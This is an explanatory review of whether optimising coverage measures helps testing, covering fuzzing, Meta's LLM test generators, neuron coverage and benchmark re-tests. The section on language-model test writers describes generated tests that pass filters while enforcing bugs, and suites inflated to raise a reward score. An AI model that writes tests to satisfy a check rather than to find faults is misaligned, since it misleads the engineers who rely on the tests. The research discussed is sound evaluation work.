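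The 50 bugs are good evidence that coverage guidance leaves serious gaps, but not that it is a bad way to start. Years of coverage-guided fuzzing had already removed the bugs it finds easily, so any sufficiently different method would have an advantage on the rest. The coverage results also show that a fuzzer can sometimes reach more code when it is guided by something other than coverage.

Payer (2026) reports that years of fuzzing by Google have brought coverage of the Linux kernel to a plateau, so his group searched for bugs in code that fuzzers had already covered. They found that inputs had executed some blocks of that code extremely often and many others only rarely. Google Project Zero (2026), the company's security research team, calls coverage-guided fuzzing with structured inputs effective but warns that more coverage does not mean more bugs found.

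### Borgolte's charge against the field

Kevin Borgolte, who worked on StorFuzz, made the general case in *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?* (Borgolte, 2026), a keynote at a fuzzing workshop in April 2026. He quotes Goodhart's original wording and applies it to the belief that covering more code means finding more bugs. He expects this relationship to break down because fuzzers maximise coverage and benchmarks score them on it. He asks whether the goal should instead be to find as many bugs as possible in as little code as possible.

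Borgolte's main technical argument is that the same code can behave very differently with different data. A loop that copies an input into a ten-byte block of memory takes the same edges for five bytes as for fifteen, but the longer input overwrites the memory beyond the block. A sanitizer would catch this if the fuzzer happened to try fifteen bytes, but coverage doesn't steer the fuzzer toward longer inputs. Borgolte also mentions a bug that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found in CGIF, a library for GIF images. The bug came from assuming that compressing data always makes it smaller, which is almost always true. He suspects that a fuzzer rewarded for varied data could have found it.

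The results from Madadi and colleagues count against the broadest version of Borgolte's claim. Most of the fuzzers they compared were built to increase coverage, so if optimising for coverage had destroyed its relationship with bugs, a coverage ranking should not predict well which fuzzers find more bugs. Instead, it predicted the bug ranking on other programs at least as well as bug counts did. Borgolte cites this result and suggests that the bug benchmarks may be bad. That may be true of FuzzBench, but coverage also predicted as well as bug counts on Magma, where bug rankings were more reliable.

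His claim is more convincing for long campaigns. Madadi and colleagues stopped after 23 hours, whereas Borgolte says that modern fuzzers typically plateau after about 48 hours. Once fuzzers have reached nearly all the code they can, coverage is no longer useful for ranking them or for choosing which inputs they should keep. This is the extremal mechanism, because people keep relying on coverage after it has stopped rising. Projects in OSS-Fuzz run for years, so they spend most of their time on that plateau.

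Input shadowing is a separate drawback of using coverage to guide fuzzing, because a tester who only measured coverage would not discard any inputs. But fuzzing without a guide takes a million times more runs in the FUZZ example. StorFuzz keeps most of the benefit of coverage guidance while adding a second reason to retain an input, and its success suggests that supplementing code coverage is better than abandoning it.

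Borgolte also predicts that code coverage will become less useful as programmers move to languages that prevent memory errors. The remaining bugs will more often be logic errors, such as accepting messages in the wrong order, which depend heavily on stored data. Neither benchmark can test this prediction, because both consist of C and C++ programs and mostly count bugs that cause crashes. A logic error may not cause a crash, so even with well-chosen inputs, a fuzzer would need a better oracle to recognise one.

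## Language models that write tests to raise coverage or mutation score

A large language model can write a complete unit test, including a prediction of the expected result, whereas a fuzzer cannot determine what a program should return. These predictions are often wrong, so most systems run each proposed test and keep it only if it meets certain conditions. Those conditions largely determine what the remaining tests are useful for.

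### Compile, pass, add coverage

Meta used such a system, called TestGen-LLM, on Instagram and Facebook in late 2023, as Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues describe in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024). The system shows a model an existing set of tests, usually with the code they test, and asks for more. It then filters each proposed test:

1. Discard the test if it does not compile.
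2. Run it five times and discard it if it ever fails.
3. Discard it if it adds no line coverage.

An engineer reviews whatever remains.

Step 2 discards any test that has found a bug. Alshahwan and colleagues accept this because a failing test is more likely to contain a wrong assertion, and the system cannot tell the two cases apart without an oracle. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) suggests that wrong assertions are indeed the more common cause. About half of the tests in that study failed, probably mostly because the model had written the wrong expected result.

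At Meta, only 4% of TestGen-LLM's 32,531 attempts produced a test that passed all three steps of its filter. The tool improved 196 of the 1,979 test classes it worked on, and engineers accepted 73% of its improvements. In a separate experiment on 86 components, the models wrote at least one reliably passing test for 57% of the components, but only 25% got one that also added coverage. The filter also let through tests without assertions, two of which reviewers rejected in the Instagram trials.

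### How the filter can protect a bug

Suppose the programmer of the delivery-fee function typed `>` instead of `>=`, so that an order of exactly 50 wrongly costs 5 to deliver:

```
def fee(total, member):
    charge = 5
    if total > 50 or member:    # should be >=
        charge = 0
    return charge
```

No test runs this function yet, and a model proposes two:

```
assert fee(50, False) == 0    # right, but fails
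assert fee(50, False) == 5    # wrong, but passes
```

The filter discards the correct test because it fails, and keeps the wrong one because it passes and adds line coverage. When somebody later corrects the comparison, the remaining test will fail, and they will have to work out whether the correction or the test is at fault. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), an early survey, warned that generated tests could hinder repairs in this way.

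Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens when the code is faulty. They took 145 past changes to three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted mutants in or near the changed code, using only mutants that the project's own tests missed but another test could detect. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the faulty code and up to six attempts to write a test that passed and covered the changed lines.

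Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and a normal filter would have discarded those. Among the tests that passed on the faulty code, 21% enforced the fault in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas. One SciPy fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

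These percentages apply to code that already contains a fault, so the share of harmful tests in a mostly correct project would be much lower. Charoosaei and colleagues put each fault back after every later change, which makes it less surprising that 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end of the project history they studied. A better sign of the danger is that developers' own tests eventually caught only 6% of the enforced faults in Qiskit and 8% in pandas, though they caught 36% in SciPy.

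The experiment is evidence against taking expected results from the code and demanding that tests pass, but not against coverage itself, because it had no comparison group of tests written without a coverage goal.

### Coverage without the ability to find bugs

In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) make a more basic objection to coverage as a goal. A test whose assertion is logically equivalent to `assert True` can add any number of lines to coverage, but it can't reveal a bug unless the bug crashes the program. Alshahwan and colleagues suggest that some tests without assertions could be worth having because they can catch such crashes.

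Harman and colleagues propose a different standard. A test "hardens" a version of a program if it passes on that version and would correctly fail on some possible next version. A strong hardening test must also be correct to pass on the current version. The test that expects a fee of 5 for an order of 50 meets only the weaker standard. It would catch a later change that raised the fee to 6, but it should not pass on the current version.

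They recommend tracking coverage without making it a target. High coverage can arise as a by-product. In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote test inputs for chip designs and stopped work on each design once it met the benchmark's pass condition. Average coverage rose from 86.5% to 97.9%, although the agent had no coverage target. The study did not measure whether the tests found faults.

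### Meta's mutation-guided system

Meta's next system, ACH, starts from a fault instead of an unexecuted line. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployment in which the faults concerned privacy. A language model takes a description of an earlier privacy bug and plants a similar one in another class, creating a mutant. If the existing tests still pass, the model checks whether the mutant behaves the same as the original code. If it judges that the two differ, it tries to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a related research tool, MuTAP, which returns mutants that survive the model's tests to the model so that it can strengthen them.

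From 10,795 classes, ACH produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and that existing tests missed. It classified 4,660 of them as non-equivalent and wrote 571 tests, each of which caught a mutant that no existing test caught. Of these tests, 277 (49%) added no line coverage, so TestGen-LLM's filter would have discarded them.

Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140, or 73%, the same rate as for TestGen-LLM. They judged only 36% relevant to privacy, and often accepted the others because they covered non-trivial code or a tricky special case. Acceptance is a loose measure of quality, since Messenger engineers accepted 90% of their tests and WhatsApp engineers only 56%, even though the WhatsApp engineers rated theirs at least as relevant as the Messenger engineers did.

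Foster and colleagues estimate that ACH's tests killed 15% of the mutants and TestGen-LLM's killed 2.4%. The comparison favours ACH because it wrote its tests for those mutants. Also, 70% of the mutants that TestGen-LLM missed were in classes for which it had produced no tests.

### Whether a mutation score is a safer target

Writing tests without assertions is the easiest way to inflate coverage, but such tests do little to raise a mutation score if a mutant counts as killed only when a test fails. Mutation scores have weaknesses of their own, though.

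ACH also requires its tests to pass on the current code, so it too can preserve existing bugs. A test that preserves a bug can even raise the mutation score. In the faulty fee function, a mutation tool might replace `>` with `>=`, which would fix the bug. The test that expects a fee of 5 for an order of 50 would then kill the correct mutant and raise the score.

Equivalent mutants make the score uncertain. Foster and colleagues checked 381 of ACH's mutants by hand and found that 137 (36%) were equivalent to the original. If nobody removed them, a perfect suite would score only 64% on this sample. But if a team with a target to meet decides which mutants to remove, it can raise its score by declaring the difficult ones equivalent.

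Automatic detection helps, although ACH's detector at first found only 47% of the equivalent mutants, and 79% of those it flagged were equivalent. Many of the mutants it missed differed from the original only in a comment describing a bug that the code did not contain. After the researchers removed added comments and filtered out identical code, the detector found 96% of the equivalent mutants, and 95% of those it flagged were equivalent. They warn that it did so well because the model's mutants tended to be either obviously different or obviously equivalent.

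A generator that can see the mutant can also fit its test too closely to it. Suppose a mutant of the fee function changes the charge from 5 to 6. This test kills it:

```
assert fee(20, False) != 6
```

The test would still pass if a programmer accidentally set the fee to 7. It would nevertheless meet ACH's requirements, because ACH gives the model both versions of the class, with the planted bug marked, and prompts it to write tests that tell them apart. A test that asserts the correct fee would catch both the planted bug and the programmer's mistake, but it would get no more credit for killing the target mutant.

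Google shows developers individual mutants during code review instead of setting a target score. A developer can dismiss an unhelpful mutant without lowering a score, so there is no incentive to argue about whether a mutant is equivalent. This does not prevent narrowly fitted tests, but a reviewer has a chance to spot them. ACH's reviewers have a similar chance because they see each test with an example of a fault it catches.

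The usefulness of mutation score also depends on how closely the mutants resemble real faults. The score correlates with how well tests detect human mistakes, but this correlation may not hold for code that language models write. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) suggest that conventional mutants do not match the models' mistakes well, in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs…?*

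### Tests chosen or guided by coverage, judged on real faults

Hamidi and colleagues had five models write programs for four sets of coding tasks and collected 6,066 faulty programs. For each one, a model wrote a pool of tests without any coverage goal. The researchers then picked tests at random, keeping those that raised statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score, until the selection matched the whole pool on that measure.

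A test suite triggers a fault when it makes the program behave wrongly, but detecting the fault also requires a correct assertion. On average, the suites selected for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those for branch coverage 38.9% and those for mutation score 32.2%. Each kind of suite detected only about 1% to 2%, and none of the measures was consistently best.

Even the full pools detected only 3% to 8% of the faults, depending on the task set, because the models had seen the faulty programs when they wrote the assertions, so selection is not the main reason for the low detection rates. Hamidi and colleagues had also removed the easy faults, so the figures do not describe an average bug. When they hid the code and had a model write new assertions from the task description, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

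*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of guiding GPT-4.1-nano towards what the existing tests had missed. The model saw either the faulty program with its unexecuted lines marked or the task description with its untested requirements marked. Another model identified the untested requirements by checking whether extra attention to a requirement made an existing test seem more consistent with the description.

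| Tasks | Guidance | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (88 faults) | Unexecuted lines | 61% | 18% |
| HumanEval (88 faults) | Untested requirements | 92% | 49% |
| LiveCodeBench (68 faults) | Unexecuted lines | 51% | 24% |
| LiveCodeBench (68 faults) | Untested requirements | 76% | 57% |

One task is to return the rounded average of the integers from n to m, or −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty program omits the −1 case. One ordinary test runs every line of this program, so there are no unexecuted lines to mark, even though the missing requirement is clear in the task description.

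The experiment changed both the target and the text the model read, so a model that had the task description but no marked requirements might also have done better than one that saw only the faulty code. Tambon and colleagues found that guidance from unexecuted lines still had some value, since across the two task sets it led to nine faults that guidance from requirements missed.

### Training a model on mutation score

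*Ockhamareto* (2026) provides the clearest result in favour of optimising a measure. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to write tests that kill mutants. Rewarding the model only for the mutation score of its whole suite raised the score from 14.5% to 18.9%, but the average suite also grew from 2.5 to 3.4 tests. The Ockhamareto method, which credits separate parts of a suite and favours short suites, reached 49.9% with 2.6 tests. MIST-RL, another reinforcement learning method, reached 31.3%.

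The improvement carried over to real mistakes. On programming-contest problems with incorrect human submissions, Ockhamareto detected 44.6% of the faults and MIST-RL 32.4%, although Ockhamareto used 38% fewer tests. Both methods involved training, so the comparison does not measure how much training improved on the original model. But if Ockhamareto had only learned to exploit quirks of mutants, its lead on human errors should have been smaller.

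### Tests that are supposed to fail

Meta has since tried reversing the filter. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a useful test passes on the old version of the code and fails once a proposed change is applied. The failure may mean that the change introduced a bug. Some of the paper's methods generated tests from the old code alone, and others also used the change.

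| How Meta generated the tests | Tests | Failed on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Old code only, must add coverage | 1,440 | 14 (1.0%) |
| Old code only, need not add coverage | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) |
| Old code only, must kill a mutant | 754 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Treat the change itself as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) |
| Use the change's purpose and risks | 811 | 52 (6.4%) |

Requiring extra coverage halved the failure rate, possibly because developers seldom change untested code. Requiring a test to kill a mutant did no better, though six failures are too few for a precise comparison.

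The most productive method also used mutants, but based them on the change being tested. A model inferred the purpose of the change, listed ways it could go wrong and turned these into mutants of the old code. Tests that killed these mutants failed on the real change eight times as often as tests written for mutants unrelated to the change.

A failure can mean that the developer intended the new behaviour, so these rates don't measure how many bugs were found. When Becker and colleagues asked engineers about 41 failures, the engineers confirmed 8 as real bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures in production.

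## Neuron coverage: the same experiment on neural networks

Code coverage reveals very little about a neural network, because the code that runs the network performs much the same arithmetic on every input. The network stores what it has learned in the numbers it multiplies by. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input executed 100% of the code for most of the networks they tested. They proposed measuring coverage of neurons instead of statements, and generated test inputs to increase neuron coverage.

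### From statements to neurons

A neuron is a unit that adds up the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, each multiplied by a learned weight, and applies a simple function to the sum. A test set covers a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one input. For a set of neurons N, a set of test inputs T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

NC(T, t) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

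where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x.

Pei and colleagues compared neurons to statements because both transform earlier results and pass them on. A neuron that outputs zero does not influence later neurons, so it resembles a statement that did not run. On the networks where one input executed all the code, that input activated less than 10% of the neurons.

They illustrated the idea with a network that tells cars from faces and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. The network might mistake a clown for a car, and random photographs are unlikely to include a clown. However, neuron coverage does not require a picture of a clown either:

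| Image added to the test set | "Nose" neuron | "Red" neuron | Coverage of the two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face | active | inactive | 50% |
| Red car | inactive | active | 100% |
| Clown | active | active | 100% |

The error comes from a combination of neurons, but the measure counts each neuron separately. The clown adds no coverage, and neither does the test for a recoverable error in Google's example.

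DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, starts with several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they agree. It changes the input step by step to make one network disagree with the others and to activate neurons that no earlier input had activated. The disagreement serves as the oracle, since at least one network must be wrong. This oracle misses any error that all the networks share.

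DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one case, a self-driving system correctly turned left on a road, but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. The generated inputs also achieved about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. But the search directly rewarded disagreement between networks, so these results do not show that coverage helped to find the errors. Pei and colleagues noted that high neuron coverage alone may not lead to many errors.

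### How easily neuron coverage saturates

Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cite an experiment in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% neuron coverage. In their own tests, two inputs were enough to activate every neuron in LeNet-1, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They could still find many errors after reaching full coverage.

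Saturation depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, rescaled the outputs in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and measured coverage on eight networks before changing any images. The averages were:

| Threshold | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% |
| 0.2 | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% |

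A program statement either runs or does not, but no natural threshold separates active neurons from inactive ones. A tester can therefore get high or negligible coverage from the same images by changing the threshold.

Researchers have proposed several stricter variants. K-multisection coverage takes the range of outputs each neuron produced during training, divides it into k sections, and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside that range, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it.

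Sekhon and Fleming proposed a criterion partly inspired by MC/DC. It takes two neurons from one layer and one from the next, and requires tests to produce every on-off combination for each pair among the three. On three digit-recognition networks, ten random inputs reached 8.9% coverage on this criterion and 30.5% neuron coverage, while 550 generated inputs reached 31% and 98.5%. The new criterion is harder to satisfy, but the experiment did not test whether aiming for it finds more errors than aiming for neuron coverage with the same generator.

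### Adding coverage to an adversarial attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the most direct test of neuron coverage as a target. They started with two standard adversarial attacks, which are methods for finding small changes to an input that make a network give the wrong answer. They then added a term that rewards the attack for spreading activity across more neurons. For one of the attacks, the search looks for the change δ to an image x that minimises

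α·L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ·Σ D(outₗ(x + δ), U).

The loss L is low when the network gives a wrong answer, and α sets its weight. The second term is the largest change to any pixel. D measures how far the activity in layer l is from U, an even spread across the layer's neurons. The sum runs over the layers the researchers targeted. A larger λ puts more weight on spreading the activity evenly, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary attack.

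Four of the eight networks recognised handwritten digits, two classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and two steered a car from camera images. They ranged in size from 478 to 563,210 neurons. The researchers generated 2,095 test suites, each from 100 images, with different attacks, settings and values of λ. They judged each suite by how many errors it caused, how natural its images looked and how evenly the network's answers were spread across the possible classes.

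Harel-Canada and colleagues found that the average share of images that fooled the network fell steadily as λ rose:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

This does not show that coverage itself makes tests worse, because almost any added goal would make the search less effective at causing errors. The added term also rewards evenly spread activity, which is not quite the same as coverage. On one of the steering networks, average coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by 16% from its original value.

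The researchers also correlated neuron coverage with attack success for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Of the 64 correlations, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. They concluded that higher coverage leads to fewer defects. But most of the correlations were weak, and their averages across networks were between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold. The data support only the more modest conclusion that neuron coverage is a poor guide to how many errors a suite will cause.

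The evidence on naturalness is somewhat stronger. Harel-Canada and colleagues used two automatic measures. The first, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the generated images with the originals. By this measure, suites with higher coverage tended to be further from the originals in 24 of 32 comparisons on the photograph and driving networks, though many of the results for one attack were not statistically significant. The second measure gave more mixed results.

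An error on an unrecognisable image may not be a fault. When the researchers ran DeepXplore and a similar tool called DeepTest, the tools turned many driving scenes completely white but kept the original steering angles as the "correct" answers, even though nobody could tell from a white image which way to steer.

The correlations give less support to the third claim, that higher coverage skews a network's answers towards a few classes. Only 21 of the 64 correlations were negative, and the average was slightly positive for both attacks at every threshold. A demonstration with handwritten digits provides better evidence. The researchers took 30 images of each digit, all of which the network classified correctly, and changed them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8.

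An 8 tends to activate more neurons than other digits, so making other digits look like an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage. This is a clear case of the causal mechanism behind Goodhart's law. A varied set of digits covers more neurons than a set of 6s, but the search raised coverage by making the network's answers less varied.

### Whether coverage or the search found the errors

A year earlier, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had offered an explanation for the apparent success of coverage-based testing. Its preliminary experiments suggested that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs are very sparse there. A search for adversarial examples can therefore find errors and increase coverage at the same time, even if the coverage doesn't help find the errors. According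 to the paper, the reported fault detection more likely came from this search than from high coverage.

Other researchers have examined whether coverage correlates with robustness, a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters the input. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that the correlation is limited. A later review of the field, *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), reports that models with higher coverage are not always better and that coverage criteria are often less effective than adversarial methods.

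Coverage helps less in testing neural networks than in fuzzing, where crashes are too rare to guide the search. With an image classifier, a search can calculate how each pixel affects the network's answer and change the pixels to move directly towards an error.

### Where the analogy with code breaks down

A test must run a faulty statement to expose it, but a neuron can cause an error by staying inactive. For example, a network might mistake a clown for a car because a neuron that should respond to faces did not activate. The clown image reveals the error without covering that neuron, while a test set that covers it with an ordinary face may never reveal the problem.

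The analogy also assumes that each neuron does a separate job. Harel-Canada and colleagues dispute this, citing visualisations in which a single neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. They also argue that maximising coverage would be a poor goal even if every neuron detected only one feature. Suppose a driving network has one neuron for vehicles and one for stop signs. A single picture containing both gives full coverage, but a tester would also want pictures with only a vehicle, only a stop sign, or neither. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, but the one pattern in which every neuron is active is enough for full coverage.

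Requiring tests to cover every pattern is impractical. Even ten neurons have 1,024 patterns, and many of the patterns in a real network may not correspond to any natural input. A developer can often read a program's code to find out why a branch is unreachable, but nobody can inspect a network in the same way to decide which untested patterns matter.

### Measuring a whole layer

*You Can't See the Forest for Its Trees* (2021) proposed a criterion called NeuraL Coverage, or NLC, which measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary. Its designers presented it at a leading software engineering conference, ICSE, in 2023. NLC needs no threshold and takes account of relationships between neurons. For a layer with m neurons, it is

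NLC = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of the outputs of neurons i and j across the test inputs. The score for the network is the sum over its layers. In the designers' experiments, NLC outperformed earlier criteria.

Kim and colleagues argue that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion, because adding a test can lower it. Suppose a single neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two inputs. The variance, and therefore the NLC, is 100. Adding two more inputs, on which the neuron outputs 5 and −5, lowers the NLC to 62.5.

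The designers dealt with this by ignoring any input that lowers the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the inputs that give 5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 after the other two. If they come last, the score reaches 100 and stays there. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test sets 20 times and found that the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

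The example also suggests that a generator that maximises NLC would tend to neglect ordinary cases, because extreme outputs raise the score while ordinary inputs often lower it. NLC also has no maximum score that would indicate when to stop. K-multisection coverage avoids the first problem, because a section stays covered no matter how many other inputs the tester adds.

Layers also contribute unequally to NLC. In every network Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the total. They recommend reporting layers separately, as code coverage tools do for files and functions.

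Kim and colleagues also object to the evidence for NLC. Its designers assumed that 10,000 real images must be more diverse than the same number of noisy copies of 100 images, and gave a criterion credit for ranking the sets in that order. Kim and colleagues compared the sets by the patterns of neuron activity they produced. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced almost the same overall pattern as the full set, while copies of 100 similar images produced one about 190 times further from it. Whether noisy copies are less diverse therefore depends on which images the researcher copies and how they measure diversity.

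The designers also assumed that images altered without changing the network's answer would make a weaker test set than the originals. Kim and colleagues tested this with 101 artificially faulty versions of a network. The original images detected 44 of the faults and the altered ones 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it doesn't support the assumption that they are worse.

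Kim and colleagues still agree that NLC could help to guide automated tools that generate inputs, and they consider the designers' separate experiment on that use properly designed. Their main complaint is that a developer cannot use NLC to judge how complete a test set is.

### Coverage criteria for language models

Most of this research used image classifiers, but *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven criteria on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. It treated the outputs of each transformer block's main components as neurons and averaged them over all the words or word fragments in a text. The models included BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, all small by current standards.

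The first experiment separated the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs. It started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, from which two altered sets were made. Small changes to letters or words left the model's answer the same in the first set and made it wrong in the second. If a criterion is sensitive to errors, adding the second set should raise coverage much more than adding the first.

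The table shows the average increase in coverage, in percentage points, across three types of transformer. Causal coverage is the share of connections between neurons for which the tests reveal a causal influence.

| Criterion | Harmless changes | Changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| K-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Boundary coverage | 20.6 | 20.6 |
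| Strong activation coverage | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| Causal coverage | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Many of the differences were statistically significant but too small to help recognise a test set that exposes errors. Nearly all the extra coverage came from adding unfamiliar texts. Adding the error-causing texts raised boundary coverage by about 20 points, so the metric would have looked very sensitive to errors without the comparison set.

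The criteria did better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of real texts with two sets of altered copies, one larger than the other, made from a small subset. As expected, most criteria gave the real texts the highest coverage and the smaller set of copies the lowest. This order held in 44 of 55 comparisons, and NLC and its order-dependent version accounted for 6 of the 11 failures. The expected order came from the NLC study, so Kim and colleagues' objection applies to this experiment too.

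A second test of variety relied on a less questionable assumption. It compared coverage for texts from one category, twice as many texts from that category, and the same number drawn from two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 comparisons. Ren and colleagues suggest that coverage could help developers select a balanced set of texts when they can label only a few. Code coverage also performed relatively well when used to choose among existing inputs.

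In their last experiment, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide how they generated new texts. Starting from 1,000 texts, they replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words until they had 10,000 new texts. The coverage-guided versions of this procedure kept a text for further changes if it raised coverage.

| Guidance | Texts that caused errors, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
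| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone made almost no difference, but the three criteria together produced 29% more errors than random changes did. The combination also reduced output quality more than random changes did on translation and summarisation tasks. This is the most favourable result for coverage as a target in this group of studies, although Ren and colleagues call the improvement slight and warn that it may not justify the computation it requires.

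The comparison may overstate the benefit. The guided search kept changing texts it had already altered, while the baseline made random changes to the original texts, so some of the additional errors could come from greater distortion. A fairer baseline would have kept altered texts at random for further changes. Ren and colleagues also left out of the comparison the dedicated attack methods from their first experiment, which search directly for a wrong answer. For image classifiers, such methods were the main reason to doubt that coverage was needed.

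## Machine-learning benchmarks: reused test sets, fresh replacements and leaderboards

Developers have tuned and compared models on the same few benchmarks for years. To measure how much this has distorted the scores, researchers build a new test set using the same procedure as the old one, then compare existing models' scores on both. Developers could not have tuned those models to the new questions, which did not exist at the time.

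A model may do worse on the new questions because its developers kept whichever versions happened to do well on the old ones, or because the old questions were in its training data (contamination). The new questions may also be harder, in which case the drop is not due to optimisation. Re-testing with new questions cannot detect training on material that merely resembles the test, because such training raises the score on both sets.

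### New images for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known re-test, reported in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They chose CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, and gave the labellers the original instructions.

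Let A be a model's accuracy on the old test set and A′ its accuracy on the new one. Let T and T′ be the accuracies it would have on an unlimited supply of images made by the old and new procedures. Then

A − A′ = (A − T) + (T − T′) + (T′ − A′).

The first bracket contains any inflation from tuning to the old test set, and the second contains any difference in difficulty. The third contains the effect of chance in choosing the new images, which is rarely more than 1 percentage point for 10,000 images.

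Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, as these examples show:

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
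| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The most accurate models tended to lose the least. If tuning had caused the drops, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new images was roughly 1.69 times accuracy on the old ones minus 72.7 points, so a model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old images went from about 79% to 88% on the new ones. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11.

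The slope for CIFAR-10 makes the result look better than it is, because a model that is already close to 100% has little room to fall. Recht and colleagues also compared accuracies on a scale that allows for this, by converting each to a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2). On that scale, the three CIFAR-10 models in the table lost between 0.45 and 0.47, and the three ImageNet models between 0.32 and 0.35. Later models lost about as much as earlier ones. This is still evidence against tuning as the main cause, since tuning should have made later models lose more.

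Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. For ImageNet, crowdworkers looked at grids of candidate photographs and selected those that showed a given object. From the same pool, the researchers built three correctly labelled test sets that differed in how often workers had selected the images. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the selection rate was 73%, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 2.1 points higher at 93%. A detail of image selection can thus change scores by about 14 points. However, the original images had a selection rate of 71%, close to the 73% of the set with the largest drop, so selection rate alone does not explain that drop.

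The re-test also cannot rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount. To check this, researchers need two test sets drawn at random from the same collection, with one kept hidden.

### Competitions with a hidden test set

The competition platform Kaggle ranks competitors during a contest on a public part of the test data and decides the final ranking on a private part, which it uses only once. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings for over one hundred competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots several exceptions with large gaps between public and private scores.

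These reassuring results may not extend to small test sets. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest for solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. They acknowledged the risk of overfitting. For 10,000 models, the formula for a fixed list of models gives a margin of error of 25 points with 100 tasks and 2.5 points with 10,000 tasks.

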